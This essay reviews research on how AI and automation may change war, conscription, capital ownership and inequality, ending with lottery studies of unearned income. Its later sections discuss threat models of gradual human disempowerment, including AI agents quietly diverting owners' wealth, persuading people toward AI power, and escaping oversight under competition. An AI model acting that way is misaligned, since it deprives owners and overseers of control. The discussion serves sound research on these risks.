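Whether a state has enough weapons depends on how many its rival has, whereas a household that can afford three times as many refrigerators soon has enough of them. In his Forethought essay, Trammell uses the term "contest goods" for things whose value depends on how much of them others have, such as weapons, lawyers and advertising. He argues that if everyone doubles their supply of such a good, an extra unit should in the central case lose about half its value, so total spending on the good stays the same.

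Suppose victory is worth 400 to each of the two states. When both have strength *x*, one more unit of strength raises a side's chance of winning by about 1/(4*x*), which is worth 100/*x*. With soldiers, each unit costs 1, so each state keeps buying until *x* reaches 100. If machines cut that cost to a third, each state buys 300 units, still spends 100, and is no safer than before.

Trammell also describes how the share of spending devoted to a contest could fall or rise. If the evidence decides a lawsuit once both sides have competent lawyers, more lawyers are useless and their share of spending falls. Nuclear weapons may be similar, since a state that can already destroy its rival gains little from more warheads. But if luck matters less when forces are large, so that the stronger side almost always wins, a small lead is very valuable and the military share of spending can keep rising. In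 the example, if the chances of winning depended on the squares of the two strengths, each state would spend 200, and their combined spending would equal the value of victory.

That money would go to the owners of the factories and computers behind the weapons, with little left for soldiers. But Trammell assumes that winning doesn't depend on people taking part, and whether that is true of war is a question for political science.

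### Gartzke's argument about machines and harm

The political scientist Erik Gartzke treats an army somewhat like a factory that turns labour and equipment into security. His *Blood and robots* (2019) explains why armies have long wanted to replace people but have only partly managed it. Tanks, artillery and aircraft put fewer people in the line of fire, but combat involves a great many judgements that, until recently, only people on the spot could make. His 2018 slides, *Democracy and Robots*, add that mechanisation increased the amount of thinking an army needed, and machines that replaced muscle still needed crews. Remote control lets people make the same judgements from far away, and AI could make some of them without people.

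To predict what follows, he starts from a standard theory of why states fight at all. War is wasteful, and nearly every war ends in a settlement that both sides could have agreed at the start. They often fight because they disagree about who would win or how much each would endure, and because both have reasons to bluff. Fighting shows each side what the other can do and what it is willing to lose. Gartzke draws three conclusions about machines:

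- To the extent that they make fighting cheaper, conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive.
- Automation will strengthen ground forces in particular, reversing an earlier trend.
- Armies will have weaker inhibitions about attacking civilians.

Gartzke expects conflicts to become more frequent because a government that risks only machines needs less public support to start one. He expects them to last longer because the enemy learns little from the loss of machines about how much the government would sacrifice, and an enemy that cares more about the outcome may decide to wait. But he also expects some weak states to give in without fighting, and he thinks automation may change where wars happen more than how many there are. In his slides, he describes the net effect on war as uncertain.

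Ground forces matter because controlling a population takes a lot of people. The slides call bombers and submarines "pretty poor at crowd control" and suggest that the labour cost of occupation helped to end European colonialism. Cheap ground robots could patrol a conquered city for much less, and the slides warn of a second colonial era.

Gartzke argues that a government whose robot army has been destroyed can still refuse the winner's terms and build more robots. Its loss is limited and fairly predictable, since it bought the machines to spare something it valued more. If the issue matters enough, the winner will look for a way to do more harm, which could mean attacking civilians, since people are no longer on the battlefield. A weaker side with no robots has the same incentive. Gartzke notes that the United States withdrew from Mogadishu after losing 18 soldiers, while weeks of bombing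 in 1991 didn't make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping that precise bombing would limit casualties, but they ended up bombing cities.

These cases support the claim that wrecking equipment doesn't end wars more strongly than the claim that killing civilians does. Germany endured years of bombing and surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it. In 1991, a ground offensive drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Gartzke distinguishes conquest, which takes something without the owner's consent, from coercion, which needs the victim to comply. If ground robots make occupation as cheap as he expects, winners could conquer more often and would have less need to coerce. States would then still fight to harm people mainly when they want to change another government's behaviour and can't or won't occupy its country.

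Even so, under his argument, people might have almost no reason to serve as soldiers and still be the ones who die in wars.

### Voters who would rather pay than fight

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that people who had to fight and pay for a war themselves would be very cautious about starting one. That caution depends on who fights and who pays. Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that a voter with the median income will support more military force if someone else pays for it. Military equipment makes this possible because richer people pay most of the taxes that buy it.

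Suppose the mean income in a country is $80,000, the median voter earns $50,000, and everyone pays the same tax rate. Then each $100 of military equipment per person costs the median voter only $62.50. If the rich get richer while her income stays the same, her share shrinks further. But a draft could take her son as easily as anyone else's. She therefore prefers equipment to soldiers, and she may support wars that wouldn't be worth it to her if she bore an equal share of the cost.

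The French war in Algeria followed this pattern. France increased its force there from 180,000 soldiers at the end of 1955 to 450,000 in 1957, while annual spending rose from $137 million to $1.1 billion, so spending per soldier roughly tripled. Local recruits did most of the work of controlling the countryside, and the middle class largely escaped service. More recently, *Democratic Militarism* reports, British soldiers called firing a Javelin, an expensive anti-tank missile, "throwing a Porsche." Troops have fired more than 2,000 Javelins in Afghanistan and Iraq, where there were few tanks to target.

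Relying on equipment may be a poor choice against insurgents. Caverley cites figures showing that democracies won 62 per cent of large wars between states but only 47 per cent of their campaigns against insurgents abroad. Non-democracies won 40 per cent of the large wars and 58 per cent of the campaigns against insurgents. He suggests that voters accept a less effective army because it is cheaper for them. The percentages alone can't show this, since democracies may also choose harder campaigns.

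Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, praise the book but doubt that voters drive military policy to this extent. David Lake points out that studies of other kinds of spending have found little support for the underlying theory, in which the median voter taxes the rich. Christopher Coyne adds that arms makers also shape what governments buy. Lobbying helped keep one version of the Global Hawk drone in production after members of the US Air Force suggested dropping it. Elizabeth Saunders finds a weaker version of Caverley's theory more plausible, in which most voters pay little attention to foreign policy, so an army that costs them little leaves leaders freer to act. Either version gives a government a reason to replace soldiers with machines.

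### Why uncrewed weapons appeal to democracies

Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, counted 34 countries with medium or large drones in 2011, and 24 of them were democracies. Wealth partly explains this, but they argue that democracies also have three particular reasons to want drones. Drones seem cheaper than crewed aircraft, which suits governments that have to justify their spending. They keep soldiers out of danger, which matters most in wars that a country has chosen to fight. They can also wait for hours over a target without risking a pilot, so they seem to allow precise attacks that comply with the laws of war.

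The same weapons can defeat all three purposes. Rivals can copy the technology, so an expensive lead soon disappears. A single Reaper, a large armed American drone, could need as many as 170 people to launch, control, recover and repair it and to handle its images. Gartzke also argues that enemies who can't reach the pilots may attack civilians. Leaders may also start wars they would otherwise have avoided. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it didn't need permission from Congress for its campaign in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were at risk.

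Dictatorships also have good reasons to buy drones, as Russia's use of them in Ukraine shows. Sauer and Schörnig's argument is really about which states adopt drones first. Once one state has cheaper military strength, its rivals face the choice in the contest example, whether or not they hold elections.

It is less clear that sparing soldiers makes leaders more willing to fight. If it does, conscription should make them less willing, but Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence for this "at best inconclusive". Researchers have also tested the idea on voters and officials with survey experiments and wargames.

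### How technology created and ended the mass army

States haven't always wanted more soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Their table covers years when these states were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Largest force | Average share of population serving |
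|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 2,000,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 12,500,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, armies mostly took their food from the land they crossed. Napoleon's troops had to keep moving partly because they would otherwise have starved. Even if a state could have recruited an army of millions, it would have run out of food almost at once. Trains could carry both soldiers and supplies, and the telegraph let commanders direct armies of that size.

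From 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, wartime forces were on average about 2 million larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. From 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical, the share fell by 2 points, back to about where it had been before 1859. Missiles, lasers and satellites let states destroy distant targets without sending an army. The French Revolution made no clear difference to the size of forces across the great powers, though many historians credit it with inventing the mass army.

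The evidence that railways affected army size is stronger than the evidence that cruise missiles did. A state might build railways because it wants a large army, but Onorato and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments expecting war mostly took control of existing lines rather than laying more track. They have no similar check for cruise missiles. Great powers also fought few wars after 1970 and already had nuclear weapons by then, which could also explain why their armies shrank.

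Better machines do not always reduce the need for soldiers. For about a century, industrial technology made each extra soldier more useful. AI could do the same for a while if armies need many people to operate, supply and repair AI weapons.

### What states gave the people they needed as soldiers

Governments that needed millions of soldiers had to get them to accept the danger. In an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites did this by providing public services, taking less for themselves and encouraging people to feel part of one nation. If they are right, people who no longer serve could lose some bargaining power.

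*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways that conscription might lead to voting rights. Conscripts might accept service only in return for the vote, or rulers might fear a revolt by the armed men they had gathered. A bargain should matter most during a war, when conscripts risk their lives, and should benefit men in particular. Fear of revolt should matter most just after a war, when the troops come home, and should lead to wider democratic reforms.

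Ingesson and colleagues tested this with records from the early 19th century to about 2000, leaving out countries where all men could already vote. In 1,371 yearly observations, governments extended the vote to more men 47 times. Conscription made this more likely, but only in wartime. It had no detectable effect on women's voting rights or on other democratic reforms. This fits the idea that governments traded the vote for military service better than the idea that they feared revolt. Governments have also rewarded soldiers in other ways. The first large public pension system in the United States supported Civil War veterans and their families, and the G.I. Bill helped veterans of the Second World War. Ingesson and colleagues also cite work by Scheve and Stasavage that links high taxes on the rich in the 20th century to the sacrifices of the two world wars.

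There is also evidence against a strong link. Forty-seven reforms is a small sample, and an earlier study by Stephan Pfaffenzeller found no effect of conscription on democracy, though it mostly compared countries instead of following them over time. Other researchers attribute extensions of the vote mainly to the threat of revolution, whether or not the state had a conscript army. Women gained the vote although few states conscripted them. According to Teele's *Women & the Vote*, they most commonly gained it gradually, with politicians supporting women's suffrage if they expected women to vote for their party.

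Rights may also outlast the need that produced them. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. But both still needed people to work and pay taxes, and neither had machines that could police a population. Gartzke fears that military automation will change this, because robots that can hold down a foreign country cheaply can do the same at home, where elites will have less need of people's loyalty. The history of the draft can't test that fear, because no state has yet been able to do without both its citizens' work and their military service.

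### Leaving the battlefield or giving up command

Most of these theories explain why people would leave the battlefield, but those people might not spend less time on war. A drone pilot in an office is still a soldier, and so are many of the 170 people involved in operating a Reaper. For war to take up less and less of people's time, machines would also have to replace pilots, mechanics, analysts and planners.

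Rivalry could also lead states to remove people from command. Sauer and Schörnig describe how drone operators went from flying one aircraft to supervising several that mostly flew themselves. They argue that as machines act faster, waiting for a person becomes an unacceptable disadvantage. In the contest example, if human approval cuts the strength of one side's machines from 300 to 150, its chance of winning drops from 50 to 33 per cent. Some weapons, such as the American Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles, already fire without waiting for a person.

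But a fast machine that attacks the wrong target could bring another country into the war, and avoiding that may be worth a delay. Governments usually have hours or days to decide whether to begin a war or accept a settlement, so they gain much less by taking people out of those decisions. A state could let machines choose targets within seconds while people still decide what to fight for and when to stop. The theories don't establish whether those people would understand a war between machines well enough to decide sensibly.

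## Arguments about people who live from what they own

Deciding what a war is for takes much less time than fighting it, just as owning a company takes much less time than running it. In the future Christiano described, AI agents run competing companies, while people own the companies, choose their goals, buy their products and vote on the laws the companies must follow. Even if agents become good enough to run the companies, that future still depends on people keeping these roles.

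Today these roles support each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US national output, and that consumers mostly have money because they work. Their spending leads companies to make what people want. Once wages are a small part of income, people can steer the economy this way only if they own capital or receive payments from a state.

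### Copying whatever works

Christiano named the optimistic view of ownership in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world where some AI systems serve people and others pursue their own aims. The assumption is that for anything an independent AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. "Stealing" here means copying. If an independent AI with 1 per cent of the world's wealth would buy chip factories, people with 1 per cent could have their own AI do the same, without knowing anything about chips. People who began with nearly all the world's wealth would then keep nearly all of it, and could decide later how to use it.

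In the comments under the essay, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, objected that this is more a goal than a fact, since somebody has to build AI that can do it. Dai also saw a conflict between obeying people and competing well, because an obedient AI would carry out its owner's mistakes and rivals could exploit them. Christiano answered that he meant something closer to "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", rather than a specific order such as starting a car company because cars are profitable.

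Dai replied that Christiano's earlier examples of safe AI involved much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. An owner can easily check whether an appointment is in the diary, but it is much harder to check whether an AI that manages a company has really left its owner in control. Christiano said the narrow systems were only steps towards training a more capable one. His argument therefore depends on AI that people can trust with broad instructions whose results they can't easily check, and he acknowledged that his proposal for building it had big problems.

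People might also fail to use such AI well. Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to an untrustworthy system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Others might care less about the distant future than an independent AI does, and so invest less. He expected people to lose some influence this way once, without changing the basic picture. Dai wasn't sure it would happen only once.

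### Retired among the machines

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains that typically think 1,000 times faster than people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that all humans would have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. That wouldn't help people who own nothing, so Hanson advised making sure that everyone has assets or insurance before the change begins, because it might then take only five years.

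In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), Hanson asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. He doubts they would look for one whose people were short, sickly and stupid. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they want cheap goods, people they like and neighbours who don't steal. Hanson thinks people should judge highly capable machines the same way, and care more about whether the machines respect property than about whether they share human values. He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings could support many descendants if property stays secure, because investments have long paid good returns.

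Why would the machines leave that property alone? In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. Many of them thought that only empathy stops everyone else from killing retirees and taking their things, but he believes there are economic reasons too. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, starts from the rule that theft is profitable if the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus what the owner would have produced with it. Under this rule, only the cost of theft protects retirees, because they produce nothing.

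AI systems could still have a strong reason not to steal from humans. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argues that people should give AI systems property rights. The systems would then depend on the law of property, which stealing from humans would damage. They might also fear that their own property would be taken next.

A commenter under Hanson's post objected that this kind of protection could fail because humans are easy to tell apart from machines, so AI systems could agree to rob only humans. Governments have often taken one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Hanson advises preventing such a clear division by having people and machines live intermingled and settle disputes under the same laws. That would make robbing only humans harder to organise, but not impossible.

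Even if their property is secure, retired people might dislike their position in society. Hanson calls humans in his em world marginalised because they live far from the cities where most activity takes place. A critic at Econlib (2016) called this a bizarre word for people who are retired comfortably on their investments. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an owner can grow richer every year while their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

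### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Suppose capital returns 20 per cent a year, and a woman with $1 million spends 5 per cent of her wealth each year. Her wealth grows by 15 per cent a year, while that of the other owners, who reinvest everything, grows by 20 per cent. The 20 per cent return is only an example, but some forecasts of AI-driven growth imply returns at least that high.

| Years | Her wealth | Her spending per year | Her share of all capital, compared with the start |
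|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $50,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $2 million | $101,000 | 81% |
| 16 | $9.4 million | $468,000 | 51% |
| 50 | $1.1 billion | $54 million | 12% |

Her wealth doubles in about five years, but her share shrinks by about 4% a year (1.15/1.20 ≈ 0.958), so it halves in about sixteen years.

For most purchases, only the second column matters. If machines make food and medicine cheaply, she can buy far more of them. But Hanson notes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that richer people can outbid her for things in limited supply, such as a house with a sea view. If the price of the house rises in step with total wealth, it costs about 18 times as much after sixteen years, while she has only 9.4 times as much money. The same applies to political influence, if she has to outspend others to get it, and to weapons and lawyers, which Trammell calls contest goods.

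How much she loses depends on the gap between her saving and other people's. If the other owners spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year, her share takes about 40 years to halve.

She could also keep her spending at $50,000 a year instead of letting it grow. At a 20 per cent return, $250,000 would cover that spending indefinitely, and the other $750,000 could grow as fast as anyone's wealth. In the long run, her share would fall by only a quarter, the limited loss that Christiano expected. But Dai's doubt is justified if people spend more as they get richer, which they usually do.

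### Why inequality could keep growing

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Tools were little use without workers, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can do the work themselves, Trammell and Patel expect this correction to disappear and wealth to concentrate as Piketty described.

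The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a quarter of the population split everything equally and everyone else had nothing, it would be 0.75. If only a twentieth of the population split everything, it would be 0.95.

| What the coefficient measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
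| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | well over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, as an illustration | 0.95 |

If everyone's wealth were in one fund that owned all the world's capital, the US income figure would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 when wages disappeared. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorest half of the population hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or electricity, and the very rich won't want to live in it. Land might become valuable for solar panels and factories, but the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so homeowners own very little of the land.

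At 0.95, inequality would stay the same if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and suffered no sudden losses. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because people differ in how much they save and the rich have access to better investments. Fast-growing companies are often private, so ordinary investors can't buy their shares on a stock exchange. Private companies held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. If wealth becomes very concentrated, companies will also have less reason to go public, since small savers will have little money to invest.

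Several things that now break up old fortunes would no longer do so. Founders of new companies can become richer than heirs today, but they couldn't once AI systems belonging to existing owners started the new companies instead. Young people could no longer save from wages, and poor countries could no longer catch up by putting underused workers to work with modern equipment. A family that squandered its fortune would probably never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to put money in trusts that stop their heirs from spending it.

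They conclude that a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. In one respect it should be easier to justify than today's taxes, because the economy would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But investors can move capital away from a country that taxes it more, and higher returns let them do so faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money in the other. If capital returns 5 per cent, the second country will hold twice as much as the first after about ten years. At a return of 100 per cent, this takes less than a year.

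### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 per cent. He also thinks the proposed tax would hurt workers.

Investors buy a machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for waiting. An advanced AI chip might lose 30 per cent of its value in a year, mostly because better chips come out. If investors also want 3 per cent for waiting, a chip that cost $100 has to earn $33 a year. As the number of chips grows, each new one normally earns less than the one before. Investors stop adding chips once the next one would earn less than $33. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70 or 80 per cent. Wages would shrink to almost nothing relative to capital income only if each new machine could earn the required return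 however many machines already existed.

Restrepo's model doesn't resolve this objection, because it assumes that compute grows without limit. But 33 per cent is probably too high a hurdle for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Patel mention a common rule of thumb that capital loses 5 to 10 per cent of its value a year, although they expect faster losses in future. Albrecht himself accepts that robots that build other robots cheaply would lower the hurdle.

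Inequality could also become extreme well before wages disappear. If the same people are at the top for both wages and capital income, the overall Gini coefficient is the average of the Ginis for wages and capital income, weighted by their shares of total income. If three-quarters of income came from capital, with a Gini of 0.9, and the remaining quarter still came from wages, with a Gini of 0.4, the overall Gini would be about 0.78, far above South Africa's record.

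Albrecht's argument about the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5 per cent after tax, and the state takes half of all returns. Machines then have to earn 10 per cent before tax, and nobody builds those that would have earned between 5 and 10. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people could still spend their money instead of investing it. Workers bear more of the burden when capital is easier to build and move, as Trammell and Patel expect it to be.

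The strength of this argument depends on how much people still earn from work. Someone who lives mainly on wages could lose more from the tax than they got back in payments, while someone without wages would gain from the payments. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth but think it would be worth it. In a later note, they say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not slow growth in a simple model. But ownership and political power could still become concentrated in a few hands.

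### Companies that index funds miss

Trammell and Patel expect the owners to be a small number of people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people as a whole would lose their share to AI. He compares them with European landowners, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the landowners had become minor players or irrelevant, in many countries without violence.

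The landowners would have struggled to buy a piece of every new industry, even by selling land, because most of the growth came from new firms. Many industrialists started with a small loan for one factory or mine and used the profits to buy the next, so they didn't need much of the landowners' money. Similarly, people who invest in index funds miss much of the growth of companies before the fund includes them. Even professional investors can't buy a piece of every start-up in Silicon Valley.

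If existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of new companies, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners actually capture less than half of the new value. If they kept half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1 per cent of it left after seven. Faster growth would also make each round shorter. He still expects people to live much better than they do now, because the economy would grow so much.

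But the landowners lost their place to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, the newcomers would have to be AI systems that keep what they earn. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build such systems. He thinks they might appear by mistake, through the actions of hostile people, or because companies gradually give their agents more independence.

Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of advanced AI, finds the argument about ownership unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his response to Kulveit and colleagues, he points out that if AI systems receive no wages, all income from capital goes to people. If they do receive wages, competition from new copies should push their pay down to the cost of the compute they run on, leaving them little to save. States could also tax their income at more than 50 per cent. One critic replied that successful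 companies can earn more than their costs and grow for years despite competition, and that AI systems might do the same.

Davidson also thinks people don't need index funds, because they could have AI look for promising new companies and invest for them, as venture capital firms do for their clients today. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf objected that good advice doesn't help people who aren't allowed to act on it. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The commenter suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and of rules that discourage companies from going public.

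Another commenter replied that such rules should restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The first commenter answered that an AI system working inside one of the successful companies could copy itself and build on its advantage very quickly. But a person with the same access could also use AI, so it isn't clear why the AI system would pull ahead. The rules much more clearly favor people who are allowed to invest over people who aren't. This supports Trammell and Patel, who observe that the sultan of Oman can buy into xAI but an American with an ordinary retirement account can't.

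### Owners who can't follow what their agents do

Shareholders already have limited control over companies. Managers know far more about the business and have more reason to care about it than someone who owns a small share of hundreds of firms. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their owners and work in industries their owners don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues point out that competition would discourage companies from closing the gap through strict human oversight.

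They describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people remain well off, but more and more of the economy goes into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors compared future owners to the British monarch. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. The monarch once had a lot of say in how much they collected and how to spend it, but now has almost none. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power so quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. That history looks more like an open takeover by AI than a gradual one.

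The same commenter thought persuasion had also played a part. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked aristocratic privilege, because few defenders of privilege were as witty. AI systems might argue for their own power just as well and win people over. But skill at writing would no longer be scarce, so people who disagreed could pay for equally good arguments against them. The commenter thought this might work even if those people could fund only 1 per cent of what AI produced.

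Davidson doesn't think owners need to understand the details. A person could compete by letting a faithful AI make as much money as possible and never checking on it. Such systems might also make better decisions than people, who are often selfish or incompetent. He guesses that even if developers work out how to make AI faithful, a small group could still gain extreme power. He considers this about ten times more likely than all people losing power.

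The AI would have to be almost completely faithful, though. Suppose a man reinvests everything in the world where capital returns 20 per cent, but his AI diverts 2 per cent of his wealth each year to its own aims. His wealth still grows by 18 per cent a year, so he may not notice anything wrong, but his share of the world's capital halves in about 41 years. When Davidson tried to make the best case for Kulveit's side, he imagined a much worse situation in which people can compete only by using AI that diverts more than 99 per cent of what it produces.

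Owners might accept such a bad deal if the more faithful AI was much less productive. One of the paper's authors expects this kind of trade-off and thinks competition could therefore keep people from using safe AI even after somebody had invented it. Some owners might knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let AI take over afterwards. Davidson replied that only a few governments and companies lead the field, so they should be able to agree on limits, especially with honest AI advisers to warn them. His opponent doubted this, partly because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperating.

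### States that no longer need their citizens

All ownership depends on a state to enforce it. States now have practical reasons to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that these reasons will disappear. A state that taxes workers gains from good schools and honest courts because they make workers more productive, whereas one that gets its money from AI companies gains more from power stations and data centres.

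They base this on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries with resource incomes of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

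Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which can make even a dictator share wealth. Drago and Laine don't expect that threat to protect people from a state with advanced AI, because the state could spot opponents early and use drones against an uprising. Gartzke similarly fears that robots could police a population cheaply.

Norway has come closest to the future that Christiano described. Its state fund invests the country's oil money and is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

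This evidence is encouraging for people who already live in strong democracies, but much less so for everyone else. Even for people in strong democracies, the evidence is limited, because no oil state has ever been able to do without its people altogether. Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and defend the country.

Relying on investments also makes it more dangerous to lose them. Davidson asked why the state's protection would matter more than it does today, since people already depend on it completely. The commenter who answered for Kulveit said that a worker whose savings disappear can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. So even if the state is no more likely to fail people than it is now, those without wages would suffer far more if it did.

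Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone some money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without the government having to approve it every year. But a later government could still change the rules. And if people spent all their returns, their wealth would stay the same while other people's grew. In the example with returns of 20 per cent, their share of the world's capital would halve in less than four years.

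Voters could demand more, as long as their votes count. Trammell and Patel argue that people can have power because the economy needs them or because they can do a lot of damage. AI may take away the first kind of power and spread the second, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. They hope that some less dangerous means of doing damage could give ordinary people enough leverage to keep a say in how laws are written. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines. If the threat did work, it would give a state a reason to want fewer people.

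Competition between states could also discourage governments from supporting their citizens. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxes its AI companies to fund this support might fall behind one that doesn't. They cite research by McInnes and colleagues on how weapons have shaped societies. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power became more widely spread. If an army consists of machines, the people who control them may hold power as the bronze-armed elite did.

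Keeping everyone alive might still cost such an elite very little. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1 per cent of its output would equal everything the world produces today. One person discussing Davidson's post agreed that rulers could easily afford this, but expected at least some of them to prefer to use the resources for something else, such as running AI systems designed to imitate the best of humanity.

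## Experiments on people: unearned income and war without risk to soldiers

People who received a good income from AI systems would still have to decide whether to keep their jobs. Under the simple rule for choosing between work and free time, each extra dollar of unearned income lowers people's earnings by 50 cents, and they stop working once their unearned income reaches twice a full-time wage. Lotteries test this rule well because they give some people a large income at random without changing their wages.

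### Lottery winners in Massachusetts

In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. Their sample included 237 people who had won large prizes, paid in yearly instalments over 20 years, and 259 who had won only a small one-off prize of between $100 and $5,000. Everyone in the sample agreed to release their Social Security records, which showed their earnings in the six years before and after the win.

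For prizes of up to $100,000 a year, winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar they received. Men and women responded alike. Winners aged 55 to 65 earned nearly 30 cents less per dollar, probably because some of them retired early. The averages in the table are in 1986 dollars and include people who earned nothing.

| Group | Yearly prize | Share with earnings, year before the win | Share with earnings, six years after | Average earnings, year before | Average earnings, six years after |
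|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-off prize | none | 69% | 57% | $18,000 | $15,800 |
| All large prizes | $55,200 | 74% | 55% | $14,500 | $10,500 |
| The 43 largest prizes | $160,000 | 70% | 33% | $17,300 | $6,800 |

The average person in the sample was 50, so some would have retired in these years anyway. The share with earnings fell by 12 percentage points among winners of small prizes and by 19 points among winners of large ones, which suggests that the large prizes led about 7 in 100 winners to stop work. Yet a typical large prize was worth about $32,000 a year, more than the $20,000 or so that winners with jobs had earned on average.

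The 43 biggest winners received about nine times their former average earnings. Under the simple rule, nearly all of them should have quit, but a third still had earnings six years later. These figures are rough because the group is small and people with bigger prizes were less likely to answer the survey.

### Larger studies in Sweden and the United States

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, followed about 200,000 Swedes aged 21 to 64 who had taken part in three lotteries. One was a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest. Another sold tickets by monthly subscription, and the third invited winners of scratch tickets to draw their final prize on a morning television show. People who buy more tickets are more likely to win and may also differ in how much they want to work, so the researchers compared only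 people who had the same chance of winning a given prize.

A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 per cent of average earnings. The drop began almost at once and lasted more than ten years. Each million kronor also cut the share of winners in work by 2 percentage points and the average working week by 1.3 hours. Winners were no more likely than other people to change employer or occupation.

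Some of the scratch-ticket winners received between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month for at least ten years, when the median disposable income in Sweden was about 14,000 kronor a month. They responded much like people who had won a lump sum.

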